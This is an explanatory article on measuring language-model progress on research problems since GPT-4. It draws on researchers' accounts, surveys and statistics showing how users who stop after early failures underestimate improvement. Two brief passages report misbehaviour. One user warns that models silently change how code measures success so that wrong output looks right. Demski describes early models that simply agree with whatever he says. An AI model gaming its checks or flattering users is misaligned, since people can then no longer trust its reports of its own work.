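# Measuring how much language models have improved since GPT-4 on research problems when users give up early

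## What it means for a newer model to be better at research problems

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. People use one by typing a question or an instruction and reading the reply. Many scientists, mathematicians and engineers have tried such models on problems from their own work, and they disagree about how much the models have improved. The usual reference point is GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. Some find its successors far more useful, while others tried a model a few times, got wrong answers and stopped.

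People have long disagreed about whether newer models are better. In December 2024, while summarising an essay by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl, Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, described the opinion at the time as being that no big laboratory had made a convincing leap in the roughly two years since GPT-4. Most of the models now in use appeared after he wrote that. Whether they are better depends on which version of GPT-4 they are compared with, which problems they are used for, and what "better" means.

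### GPT-4 and its versions

GPT-4 takes in text and images and produces text. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that OpenAI first trained the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) and then adjusted it using feedback from people. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or training data. The exam results drew most of the attention, including a score in the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, but the limits OpenAI listed matter more for research. GPT-4 made up facts and reasoning errors were among its faults, it could be confidently wrong without checking its work, and it did not learn from experience.

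GPT-4 could also work with little text at once. This limit, called the context window, was about 8,000 tokens in the standard version and 32,000 in a more expensive one. OpenAI says 128,000 tokens is about 300 pages, so the standard window held roughly 19 pages, which is shorter than many research papers with their appendices.

Several models have carried the name GPT-4, so "since GPT-4" could refer to more than one baseline. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions on the same questions. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, but the June version did better on questions that require several linked facts. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo at a developers' conference on 6 November 2023 (Crouse, 2023, *OpenAI DevDay*). It had a 128,000-token context window and knowledge of events up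 to April 2023, whereas GPT-4's knowledge had mostly ended in September 2021.

GPT-4o, a single network for text, images and sound, followed on 13 May 2024. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) reports that it matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code at half the price. Willison (2024), writing the day it came out, also saw no huge leap over GPT-4 in "intelligence".

A comparison needs to specify the exact version of the older model that the newer one is measured against. OpenAI called GPT-4 Turbo more capable than GPT-4. If that is right, the same newer model will show a larger gain over the March 2023 version of GPT-4 than over GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o.

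The newer model also needs a date, because a developer can change the version behind a model name without telling users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Comparisons with GPT-4 are also harder to run because OpenAI has been switching off the old versions in its API, the interface through which other programs call its models. The March 2023 version was switched off on 26 March 2026, according to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired models. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reports that the June 2023 version and GPT-4 Turbo followed on 23 October 2026. OpenAI has set 14 January 2027 as the end date for the last dated versions of GPT-4o. The company may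 in some cases sell dedicated capacity for a retired model. Anyone without that capacity who wants the original GPT-4 as a baseline has to use saved answers.

### What developers have added since

The largest change in training came with o1, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024. o1 writes out its intermediate working at length before it answers, and OpenAI trained it to do this well with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that the model learned to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and switch approach when one was failing, and that its results improved the longer it worked.

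According to Willison's summary, Narayanan, Kapoor and Ströbl expected this to help most on problems with a clear correct answer, as in coding or mathematics. They were writing when these models were new and may have been too cautious. Still, their expectation is a reason not to infer gains on research directly from gains on exams.

Context windows have grown to about a million tokens in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, according to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026). That is well over 2,000 pages by OpenAI's conversion, so a user can now give the model many papers or the full code of a project, where a GPT-4 user had to choose an extract.

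Models can also now use tools, which are other programs such as a web search, a Python interpreter or a file store. An agent is a model that works through a task in repeated steps with such tools. The software around it, known as a harness, runs each command the model writes, feeds the result back and lets the model continue. This makes it harder to tell how much of an improvement comes from the model itself. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as a system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picks between them, and Afridi and colleagues conclude that the model and the product around it have become difficult to separate. Some of the gain since 2023 may come from the harness, and GPT-4 might also have done better with the same harness and tools.

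Lean is a proof assistant used in mathematics. It combines a programming language for writing a mathematical statement and its proof in complete formal detail with a small checking program that accepts the proof only if every step follows. Lean is older than GPT-4, but having language models write Lean proofs in quantity is a newer practice, in which a harness returns the error messages so that the model can repair faulty steps. Once Lean accepts a proof, nobody has to read it line by line for mistakes, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Most questions outside mathematics and software have no formal version to check.

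### What makes a problem research-style

Suppose a statistician has devised a new way of estimating some quantity from data. She knows that its error shrinks at a certain rate when the data points are independent, and she wants to know whether that still holds when they are not. This is a research-style problem with three features. First, she does not know the answer. Second, the question makes sense only with specialist context, including her own definitions and the two or three things she has already tried. Third, checking an answer takes a lot of work, since the error in a plausible four-page argument may be in a single line.

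An exam question on the same subject would ask a student to derive the rate for independent data. The lecturer already has the answer, the question contains everything the student needs, and marking takes a few minutes.

Real research problems are hard to use as tests because a question that nobody has answered has no answer key. As a compromise, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. The questions were lemmas, intermediate results on the way to a larger proof, and the mathematicians had solved them but not published the solutions, so no model could find them online (Harvard Mathematics Department, *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*). The people asking therefore already knew the answers, but the other two features were fully present. After a second batch,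 Mohammed Abouzaid, the Stanford mathematician who conceived the project, said one of the main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions" (quoted by Harvard FAS).

Even very difficult exam questions are unlike research problems, a point United Nations University makes about the International Mathematical Olympiad. A competitor knows that a solution exists and can be found in a few hours, but a statistician working on a research problem doesn't know either of these things in advance.

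### Four meanings of "better"

An attempt is one try by a model at one problem, within a stated limit of time or cost. The success rate is the share of attempts that give a correct or usable result. In the simplest sense, a newer model is better if it has a higher success rate, and this is the improvement noticed by a user who asks once and reads the reply.

Someone with a fixed budget may care more about how many problems get solved before the money or time runs out. That number can change a lot even with the same model. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 programming olympiad under contest rules, with 50 submissions per problem, and it scored 213 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362. An automatic grader checked those submissions. The same approach would not work for proofs that people have to check, because nobody could read 10,000 attempts.

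Uplift is the change in the speed or quality of a person's work that comes from having a model. A model can give uplift without solving anything, for instance by finding a theorem the user had missed. It can also take up more time than it saves.

In the last sense, a newer model is better if it succeeds on kinds of problem where the older model never did. This is what people usually mean by a leap, but it is hard to establish because the older model might have succeeded with more attempts. A user who makes five attempts, for example, will usually see only failures from a model that succeeds once in fifty. OpenAI faced this difficulty when it forecast GPT-4's coding results from smaller models. Very low success rates were "difficult or impossible to estimate", so it kept only problems that every model had solved at least once in a large number of samples.

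An invented case shows how these can differ. Suppose the statistician has forty open questions. Thirty are routine for a specialist, and ten need an idea that nobody has had yet. The baseline model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds on a routine question 20% of the time. The newer model costs $8 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time. Neither succeeds on the ten hard questions. Attempts are independent. Checking one answer takes her an hour, and settling a routine question without a model takes her three hours.

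| Meaning of "better" | Baseline model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt on routine questions | 20% | 40% |
| Routine questions (of 30) with at least one correct answer, at $8 per question | about 25 | 12 |
| Average hours of checking per correct answer (3 hours without a model) | 5 | 2.5 |
| Hard questions (of 10) with a correct answer | 0 | 0 |

The newer model has a 40% chance of solving a problem in one attempt, twice the baseline model's 20%, but it is less than half as likely to solve the problem for the same money. Eight dollars buys one attempt with the newer model or eight with the baseline, and the chance that at least one of those eight succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%.

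But the second row counts a question as solved if any of the answers is correct, and she has to find the correct one. If she instead limits herself to three hours of checking per question, she can read three answers from either model. At least one of the three is correct on 49% of routine questions with the baseline model and 78% with the newer model. So we have to specify what a budget counts. If Lean could check the answers for her, the cheap model would do better again.

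In this example, uplift goes from negative to positive. With the baseline model, she spends five hours on average to get a result she could have had in three without it, so she is right to give it up. The newer model saves her half an hour. A colleague who works only on the hard questions sees no progress, so the two can disagree about whether the model has improved even though both report their experience accurately.

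### The user who stopped trying

Suppose another colleague tried GPT-4 on four of his own problems in the spring of 2023, got four wrong answers and went back to working without it. He may well have an opinion today about how much the models have improved, but he cannot base it on his own experience. His four failures are not evidence for or against later models, because he has not tried any, and they are thin evidence even about GPT-4.

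Relying only on people who kept going does not solve this problem, because their reports will probably be too favourable. They are likely to be the ones whose first attempts went well or whose problems happened to suit the models. Statisticians call this a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people, problems or attempts observed differ from those not observed. It can also be unclear which model a person tried. OpenAI added GPT-4o to ChatGPT's free tier in 2024 with a cap on messages, and GPT-5's router chooses a model for the user, so a researcher who says that "ChatGPT" failed last year may not know which model they used.

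Several kinds of evidence can fill part of the gap. Researchers' own reports cover real problems, but they come from people who chose whether to carry on or stop. Probability theory gives the size of the distortion produced by a particular stopping rule, which is whatever makes a user stop trying. Experiments with volunteers show how people react when a model makes a mistake. Testers can give an old model and a new one the same set of problems, though these tend to resemble exam questions. Unsolved problems and whole research projects are closer to the real work but much harder to grade. Randomised trials, which assign people by chance to work with or without a model, measure uplift directly.

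## What researchers report from their own use

A researcher's opinion of language models is most informative when they report several times on the same kind of work. A few researchers have done this since 2024, and most have changed their minds.

### Wentworth and Lorell

John Wentworth and David Lorell work together on agent foundations, a field that looks for exact mathematical definitions of ideas such as agency and abstraction. In about 2024, Wentworth reported that models helped little with their research. Several people suggested that the two were just bad at using models, so when a model was failing to help with some code, they asked one of these people to come and look. He concluded that their coding problems really were more complicated than his own, and that models were probably worse at them. His visit was an informal check on elicitation, the work of prompting and equipping a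 model so that it performs as well as it can. A single visit by one person is weak evidence, though most personal reports include no such check.

Wentworth was still negative about language models in 2025. He wrote that heavy users seemed to him to be mostly moving backwards while he stayed in place.

In March 2026 someone asked how useful models were for agent foundations. Wentworth answered that Lorell tried to hand something to a model at least once a day on average. The models worked best as a better search engine, finding known facts relevant to the problem. They could often write useful code, and occasionally they finished a technically dense but conceptually simple proof. They were "almost always useless" for anything novel, producing words that sounded relevant but made no sense together. Lorell was still trying models daily, so this opinion did not come from someone who had given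 up early.

The question came up again after Anthropic released Fable and OpenAI released Sol. The person asking had seen no significant difference, but admitted they had become lazy about testing. One of the pair replied that they were still testing both models, which were definitely better at things earlier models already did fairly well. Coding had sped up dramatically even before Fable because of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness. Both the person asking and the pair reported little improvement on novel theory, but only the pair were testing the new models regularly.

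By August 2026 Wentworth had changed his view, writing that models had begun to speed up his and Lorell's work meaningfully in the previous four months or so. He was also about 80% confident that two mathematical problems they had offered bounties for a year earlier had both been solved in the previous couple of months, with heavy use of models and Lean.

Both problems concern natural latents. Take measurements X and Y of two distant patches of gas in the same container. The temperature, Λ, is roughly a natural latent for them because it meets two conditions. Someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about Y from X, and either patch alone is enough to work out Λ. In the deterministic version, X and Y each fix the value of Λ on their own. The stochastic version allows Λ some randomness of its own, as long as Y gives no information about Λ beyond what X gives, and vice versa. One bounty was for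 determining whether a deterministic natural latent always exists when a stochastic one does. The other concerned a conjecture about the largest possible quantity that each of several variables fixes on its own. Both problems are difficult because the conditions need to hold only approximately.

Lorell worked on the first of these for a couple of months and produced a proof that the guarantee holds. The proof has a great many cases, and models wrote all of it in Lean. Wentworth had not looked at the proof when he announced it and was assuming that it worked. Grisha Pochuev found a counterexample to the conjecture, and describes the result as an example of how models and Lean can help independent researchers. Wentworth had read the counterexample and was mostly convinced. He valued it at $300 of the $500 on offer because the full amount was for a proof.

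These are real research problems, which makes them better evidence than most exam scores. But it is unclear how much of the change came from the models themselves. Wentworth says the models find proofs by throwing huge numbers of attempts at the wall to see what sticks, which is practical only because Lean rejects the bad ones. A GPT-4 user in 2023 who checked each proof by hand couldn't search this way. Wentworth also doesn't say how many of the ideas in Lorell's proof came from Lorell, a specialist who spent months on it.

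Wentworth still found Claude's interpretations of experimental results and its suggestions for what to do next mostly useless. He no longer needed to write code for his experiments on the inner workings of neural networks. But these experiments were fairly isolated, and he thought he could usually tell from a graph when the code was wrong. Another user warned that newer models had become better at making a wrong output look right, such as by changing how the code measures success without saying so. If so, some of the successes that users report may be errors they failed to notice.

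### Demski's notes

Abram Demski, who also works on agent foundations, gave a similar account in early 2024 of using the models of the time. When he asked for code in a language he didn't know well, the result might be junk, but he could keep pointing out problems until it worked. When he asked about the theory of AI safety, he got "garbage". The models agreed with whatever he said and summarised his points back to him, and when they attempted an argument, it was usually wrong. For his purposes, he found GPT-4 worse than Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023.

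Demski said he typed many pages of thoughts into the models, pressing enter from time to time, skimming the reply and carrying on. Readers asked about his prompts, and one said that long conversations had never worked for them. This reader instead asked a single question, then reworded it and ran it again several times. Demski might have got more out of GPT-4 that way.

He kept trying models every few months. From 2022 to 2024 he found them definitely not useful, because they produced fake mathematics and he wasted time finding the errors. By mid-2025 he reported that this had changed with Claude 3.7, released in February 2025. Its attempted proofs were still bad, but he could give it a large pile of notes and get reasonably accurate answers about them. He used to spend a day to a week rereading when he returned to a big project, and the model cut this time dramatically.

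With Claude 4, released that May, he began using a model to turn rough intuitions into proofs. He put his notes into a project and asked for definitions, then assumptions, then the theorem, then the proof. The model could handle what was already clear in his notes, and sometimes one or two steps beyond them, before going wrong. He then revised the notes, either because the model had a good idea or because a bad one helped him find the right one, and repeated the process when he got stuck. This counts as uplift, even though the model rarely got far without him.

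He also tried o3-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model, when he was especially stuck. It sometimes gave him exactly the insight he needed, but it was even better than Claude at writing proofs that looked right on a quick read and assumed the conclusion in one step. When he questioned that step, its justification could assume the conclusion again. A wrong answer from a stronger model can therefore take more work to check than one from a weaker model.

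Demski said he had not tested anything systematically, and he thought a clearer task and better notes accounted for some of the improvement. He also wrote more notes because a model could now read them. He still believed the model mattered, because the process had not worked as well with the smaller Claude Sonnet models as with Claude 4 Opus.

### Does a pleasant model just seem smarter?

Demski was replying to Thane Ruthenis, another researcher in the field. Ruthenis thought that people who judge a model by how clever it feels are easy to fool, because a developer can make it seem cleverer by improving its personality. He suspected that this explained most of people's affection for an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A GPT-4o update seemed to him to confirm this, since users said the model felt much smarter even though OpenAI appeared to have changed little except its manner. He said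 he had also been fooled by Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. Its summaries had struck him as dense and intelligent until he noticed that most of them were poor in substance.

Demski agreed that this happens and said it could happen to him too, but didn't think it explained his own results. He also considered a subtler version of the objection, that a user may read good ideas into vague text. That could explain a feeling of being understood, but not the number of correct formulas the model had written. He argued more broadly that someone who returns to a serious piece of work whenever a new model appears is much harder to fool than someone who chats with the model for ten minutes.

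Ruthenis accepted most of this. He had been criticizing first impressions, and he had noticed that newer models understood research papers more accurately. He would change his mind about the larger trend if a model produced and developed new ideas on its own. Demski's model was reliable only when it reported what was already in the notes, and its occasional good idea usually came after Demski had done 90% of the work of setting up the problem.

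By the end they mostly disagreed about how to describe the progress. Demski compared it to image resolution, in that a model with finer resolution can follow a more intricate idea before the details blur. He thought resolution was still improving about as fast as before, but that most people no longer needed more of it for their tasks, though he did. Ruthenis thought resolution was improving more slowly than it had between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Neither had a measurement that could settle this.

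A model's personality is a serious problem for quick verdicts about the model, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt Demski's report, because the tone of the text doesn't affect whether a formula is correct. It is a weaker reason still to doubt a proof that Lean has accepted.

### A company that kept its own test

ZeroPath, a company that uses language models to look for security flaws in other companies' software, does work that is somewhat like research. Nobody knows in advance whether a flaw exists, the code is too large to fit in a context window, and the model has to work out what the program is supposed to protect before it can find how that protection fails.

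Unlike most people who write about their experience, the founders had an internal benchmark, a fixed set of cases for testing each new model. Their first system used GPT-4o. When they replaced it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the summer of 2024, scores rose so much that the benchmark began to saturate, becoming so easy that it was less able to distinguish between good models. The written descriptions of flaws and the estimates of their severity also improved.

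After that, the gains nearly stopped. In the spring of 2025, one of the founders reported a minor improvement from the next version of Claude, an even smaller one from Claude 3.7, and no significant difference from any other new model, including OpenAI's reasoning models. On the main task the company used models for, o3-mini and related models did worse than the October 2024 version of Claude. The company's scanner had become much better since August 2024, but the founder attributed this to ordinary engineering. Founders of other start-ups had described the same pattern of good published scores but mediocre results in practice.

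Saturation may explain part of this, because a test that is nearly too easy cannot show a large gain. But it can't be the whole explanation, since the founder also said the company's developers had become no better at finding new flaws. Elicitation is another possible explanation. Someone doing similar work at another company saw the same results and could not tell whether the reasoning models were weak at the task or needed different prompts. Others said o1 was a poor agent without a specialised harness. ZeroPath had built its software around earlier models, so a new model's results there depend on how well it fits that software as well as how capable it is.

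People in other jobs had the opposite experience at the same time. An employee of a market research firm said that in about six months, models had gone from being worth an hour's training to being able to automate about half of the firm's work for $50 per person per month. Much of that work is getting up to speed on public information, which the models were already good at.

When someone asked in 2026 whether the gains were still so small, the founder said things were now "completely different" and that the flaws the company was finding with OpenAI's latest Codex models were "crazy". The founder gave no new benchmark score. Some indirect support came from people who check the code of Solana, a blockchain, where attacks and rewards paid for finding serious bugs had both risen suddenly. Several of them attributed this to better models. Such rewards are at least harder to earn with a plausible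 but mistaken report.

The 2025 report was probably accurate for ZeroPath's software and the models then available, but it didn't establish that progress had stopped. The 2026 answer is also not a reliable estimate of how large the later gain was.

### Going back to the same problem

In September 2024, Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave o1 a difficult complex analysis question that he had previously given GPT-4. In comments quoted by Willison (2024), he said o1 could reach a correct and well-written solution with a lot of hints, but did not come up with the key ideas by itself and made some serious mistakes. He compared working with it to advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student, and said earlier models were closer to an incompetent one.

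The comparison was inexact because Tao had asked GPT-4 to help write up a proof, not to find one. He also asked o1 a question about mathematical terminology that he had been unable to answer with a search engine in 2010. The answer was perfect, but he noted that it might have been in the training data, since human experts had answered the same question online. Tao guessed that one or two further rounds of improvement, together with other mathematical software, might produce something like a competent graduate student. These tests are now old, and developers have released many models since.

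*What it feels like to work with Mythos* describes a more recent case. Its author had asked many models to build an isochrone map, which shows how far a traveller can get from a city in a given time. This requires researching thousands of possible journeys and making many small decisions. No model before Fable did even a halfway useful job. The task stayed the same, so differences between tasks can't explain the improvement, but the author ran Fable inside Claude Code, and that harness may explain some of it.

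One participant in the discussion of *METR's 14h 50% horizon impacts the economy more than ASI* reported saving up rough ideas for AI safety projects and trying to get each new Gemini and Claude model to help with them, starting with Claude 3 Opus in 2024. This only began to work with Opus 4.6, in early 2026, and the model still made a lot of errors.

These people date the change very differently. Demski puts it in the first half of 2025, Wentworth puts it in 2026, and ZeroPath saw one large gain in 2024 and another after the spring of 2025. We would expect this if models improved fairly steadily and each person noticed when the models became good enough for a particular job, which can make a steady gain feel sudden.

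### Why the reports don't give a size

Nobody in these accounts counted attempts. Wentworth came closest when he said that Lorell tried a model at least once a day, but "almost always useless" could mean one success in twenty or one in two hundred. Anyone could try for the bounties, but only the people who succeeded had a reason to write in, so we don't know how many others asked a model for a proof and didn't get one.

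The tasks also changed. Demski brought a clearer problem to Claude 4 than he had brought to earlier models. Wentworth spent much of 2026 on experiments that needed isolated pieces of code, which models write well. People give a tool more of the work it is good at, so their overall experience can improve even if the success rate on each kind of task stays the same.

Users change too. Someone who has worked with models for two years knows what to ask for and which answers to distrust. But one participant in the discussion of Wentworth's report suggested that some heavy users had let their own skills decline, which would make a model look better by comparison.

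Differences in elicitation can make a gain look several times larger than it is. Suppose the baseline model gives a usable answer to 5% of questions in a rambling conversation and 15% when it has well-organised notes, and the newer model's rates are 10% and 30%. A researcher who held rambling conversations with the baseline model but gives the newer one organised notes will see her success rate rise from 5% to 30%. She may well credit the newer model with the whole sixfold gain, although the model only doubled her success rate and the notes tripled it. She can't separate the two effects from memory, and it may be too late to test the old model with her notes.

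Even so, one properly checked success is enough to show that a kind of success now occurs. If Lorell's proof holds up, a specialist working with a model and Lean can settle an open question of that difficulty with the model writing all the formal steps. Demski's experience shows that a model can be useful on unpublished theory when it has good notes to work from. But calculating a success rate requires counting the failures too, and measuring the gain since GPT-4 requires success rates for both models under the same conditions, which none of these people set out to collect.

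### Surveys of many users

A survey can reach people who would never write about their experience. METR (2026) questioned 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked how much AI tools had increased the speed and the value of their work. A researcher might use a model to build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of a week, but that speed adds little value if her project didn't need the display.

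The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools. METR also asked how much the tools increased the value of respondents' work, using three different wordings, and got medians between 1.4 and 2 times. For one wording, the median was 1.3 times for March 2025 (in retrospect), 2 times for March 2026, and 2.5 times for March 2027 (a forecast). If we take the first two figures at face value, the multiplier grew by about half in a year (2 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 1.5).

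This is the closest the survey comes to measuring progress, but the comparison starts in March 2025, two years after GPT-4. Each figure compares working with AI to working without it, and people had changed their tools and habits as well as their models. The 2025 estimate also relies on memory, although METR found it consistent with answers to earlier surveys.

METR gives several reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, so those who did may be unusually interested in AI. Its own staff reported lower gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew of an earlier METR study in which developers badly misjudged their own speed. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It found public results of the work for only two, and was confident that both had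 overstated the gain.

Respondents' answers were fairly consistent across questions, and METR removed only 3% of respondents for suspicious answers. This suggests that most reported what they believed, but it is weak evidence that they were right, since someone who overestimates the benefit can do so on every question.

Records of what people did with a model avoid some of the problems of relying on memory. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses transcripts of work with Claude Code to estimate time savings for seven of METR's technical staff in January 2026. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks where they used it. METR treats these numbers as a soft upper bound on the true uplift and expects the effect on overall productivity to be substantially lower.

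Part of the difference arises because a model speeds up only some of a researcher's work. If tasks suited to the model take up a fifth of her week and it makes them ten times faster, the other four-fifths still take as long as before, so the same work takes 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82 of a week. She is about 1.2 times as fast overall, though she can truthfully say that the model made some of her work ten times faster.

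## How stopping after failures distorts what users conclude

Suppose a baseline model succeeds in 5% of attempts at some kind of research-style problem, and a newer model succeeds in 20%, or four times as often. Users don't know these rates, and each of them has only a few successes and failures to judge by. How misleading these are depends on when people stop trying.

### What three failures are worth

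Someone who tries the baseline model three times has a 0.95³ chance of failing every time, or about 86%. With the newer model the chance is 0.8³, or about 51%. So just over half of the people who try the newer model three times fail every time, and to them it looks the same as the baseline model.

Three failures are still some evidence that the model hasn't improved. They are 0.857 ÷ 0.512 ≈ 1.7 times as likely if it hasn't improved as if it has (this is the likelihood ratio). If someone starts out thinking that "still 5%" and "now 20%" are equally likely, their confidence that the model has improved should fall only a little, from 50% to about 37%.

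One success does much more than one failure to tell the two models apart. A success is four times as likely from the newer model, whereas a failure is only about 1.2 times as likely from the baseline model (0.95 ÷ 0.8), because both models usually fail. It therefore takes about eight failures to cancel out one success.

A common convention is to reject a hypothesis if it would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time. By that standard, it takes fourteen failures in a row to rule out a 20% success rate. At that rate, the chance of thirteen straight failures is about 5.5% (0.8¹³), and the chance of fourteen is 4.4%. If each attempt takes 15 minutes, fourteen failures take three and a half hours.

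Fourteen is also a minimum, because the calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. A user who rewords one very hard question fourteen times learns only that the model can't answer that question, which is closer to seeing one failure than fourteen.

### When early failures decide the number of attempts

With a stopping rule added, everyone makes three attempts. Those who fail all three quit for good, and the rest continue until they have made 20. Each user then calculates their own success rate.

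If everyone had made 20 attempts with the newer model, the average of these rates would be 20%. But 51.2% of users quit after three failures and record a rate of zero. If they had continued, they would have succeeded in 3.4 of their remaining 17 attempts on average, which is 17% of 20 attempts. Their quitting therefore lowers the average by 0.512 × 17 ≈ 8.7 percentage points, to 11.3%. The same calculation for the baseline model gives 1.4%.

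Every user in this example counts correctly. The error arises because a user with an unlucky start stops and keeps a rate of 0%, while a user with a lucky start makes 17 more attempts, which bring the measured rate closer to the true rate. It doesn't help if the users who continue make 200 attempts instead of 20, since the newer model's average then drops slightly further, to 9.9%.

Quitting hides progress from most users. More than half of each group quit, so the median user reports zero for both models, and a survey that reported medians would find no improvement. A survey that reported averages would understate the gain in percentage points, finding about 10 instead of 15. It would also overstate the ratio, finding the newer model eight times as good as the older one when it is really four times as good.

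Real users follow looser rules than this one, and it takes experiments to show how quickly they give up.

### Counting attempts instead of users

The distortion disappears if we pool everyone's attempts and divide total successes by total attempts. Take 1,000 users of the newer model. About 512 quit after making 1,536 attempts between them, and the other 488 make 9,760 attempts. Of these 11,296 attempts, exactly 20% succeed on average, or about 2,259. The baseline model's pooled rate is exactly 5%.

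This is a case of Wald's identity, named after the mathematician Abraham Wald. If p is the success rate, N is the number of attempts a user makes and S is the number of successes, then

E[S] = p × E[N],

where E means the average over many users. The identity holds even though N depends on how the attempts turn out. Users decide whether to make the next attempt before they know its result, so every attempt that they do make has the same chance p of succeeding. In the same way, a gambler at a fair table can't make money on average by choosing cleverly when to leave.

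The identity requires that the average number of attempts be finite and that the decision to stop depend only on what has already happened. A user who abandons an attempt halfway because it is going badly, and then doesn't count it, breaks the second condition. The pooled rate will then be too high, because only failures are left out. People may well leave out such attempts when they recall their experience.

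The least realistic condition is that every user must also have the same success rate. Suppose instead that half of the newer model's users succeed in 5% of attempts and half in 35%, perhaps because of their field or how well they prompt. The average success rate across users is still 20%. But users in the first group make 5.4 attempts on average before stopping, while those in the second make 15.3, because people who succeed keep trying. The second group therefore makes almost three-quarters of the attempts, and the success rate across all attempts is 27%.

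In the same population, the average of the users' own rates is 14%, which is much too low, while the other way of summarising the data gives an answer that is much too high. Either error could occur even with honest and complete records. Counting only each user's first three attempts would give the right answer, 20%, because nobody has had a chance to quit by then.

### The hot stove effect

Researchers studied this pattern long before people had language models to try. Denrell and March called it the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). The name refers to a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then will not jump on a cold one either (Fujikawa, *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*).

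People who repeat what worked and avoid what didn't find out when they have overrated something, because they keep using it. When they underrate something, they stop using it and never find out. Denrell and March showed that this biases learning against options that are risky or new. A recently released model that usually fails but occasionally saves a day of work is both risky and new. The bias is weaker in people who adapt slowly or remember their results poorly, because they go back to options that let them down, including ones that really are bad.

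The effect doesn't require a dislike of risk. Denrell's *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) compares a certain payoff with an uncertain one that has the same average and a symmetric spread. Someone who is indifferent to risk can learn to prefer the certain payoff, even while following the best possible policy for learning.

People can learn to seek risk, however, if the uncertain option is negatively skewed, meaning it usually does a little better than its average and occasionally does far worse. A model that is nearly always right about routine code but sometimes makes a serious mistake would fit this description, and its users might come to trust it too much. People also become more willing to take risks when they learn how the option they passed up would have turned out. A researcher who has given up on models learns this when a colleague tries her problem on a new model and sends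 her the answer.

The bias can appear even when people don't quit completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considered learners who draw two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the two payoffs average above zero, they draw ten more; otherwise they draw one more. The mean of their final averages is −0.14, and about 59% of learners end up below zero. In our example, suppose the users who fail three times make two more attempts before they quit. The average of users' rates is then 3.1% for the baseline model and 15.4% for the newer one. Both are closer to the truth but still too low.

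Denrell also proved that the bias reverses for people who try more after a bad start, as a stubborn user might. The bias fades as people collect more observations, but it remains for those who have stopped collecting them.

According to Denrell, users who allow for how little evidence they have can avoid the problem on average, but most of them will still end up too pessimistic. He considered Bayesian learners, who start with the correct probability for each possibility and update it exactly as probability theory requires. Their beliefs are right on average, but when the payoffs and the starting beliefs both follow normal distributions, more than half of the learners finish below the true average if they sample more after good results.

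Suppose half of all new models reach a 20% success rate while the other half stay at 5%, and every user knows this. If users follow the stopping rule and update correctly, 76% of them end up thinking that their model has probably not improved, although this is true of only half the models. If everyone had made 20 attempts, the figure would be 57%. The average probability that users assign to an improvement is still correct, at 50%, because the minority who believe in an improvement are more confident than the majority who doubt it. A simple count of opinions leaves out this difference in confidence.

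### Choosing between two models

Many users have access to several models and go back to the one that has worked best. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) studied this kind of choice in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, with clinical trials and website tests in mind. They proved that each option's observed average tends to be too low if the rule for choosing the next option meets two conditions. The first, called Exploit, is that if the rule picks an option with poor results so far, it would also pick that option with better results, all else being equal. The second is that the results of an option that isn't picked don't affect which of the others is picked. If there are only two options, Exploit is enough.

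In their simplest example, which suits our two models, a user gives one problem to each model, then gives a third to whichever did better, or to the newer model if they tie. If the baseline model solves 5% of problems and the newer one solves 20%, their formulas give average recorded success rates of 3.1% and 19.6%. If she instead breaks ties in favour of the baseline model because she is used to it, the averages become 4.5% and 12.4%.

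The newer model seems more than six times as good if the user falls back on one model after a tie, but less than three times as good if she falls back on the other. Ties matter so much because both models fail on their first problem 76% of the time.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula for the size of the error. (A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which someone chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, as if between slot machines.) If the results of an option are independent draws with a fixed average, and the expected number of draws is finite, then

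average observed rate − true rate = −Cov(observed rate, number of attempts) ÷ E[number of attempts].

The covariance, Cov, is positive when users with higher observed rates also make more attempts. In the example with the stopping rule, the covariance for the newer model is 0.98 and the expected number of attempts is 11.3, so the average observed rate is too low by 0.98 ÷ 11.3 ≈ 0.087, the same 8.7 percentage points as before.

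The formula also explains why users need not underestimate models. If the people with the best results made the fewest attempts, the covariance would be negative and the observed average would be too high. Shin and colleagues therefore call the title of Nie and colleagues' paper misleading, because the paper's proof covers only an option and a stopping time that were both fixed in advance.

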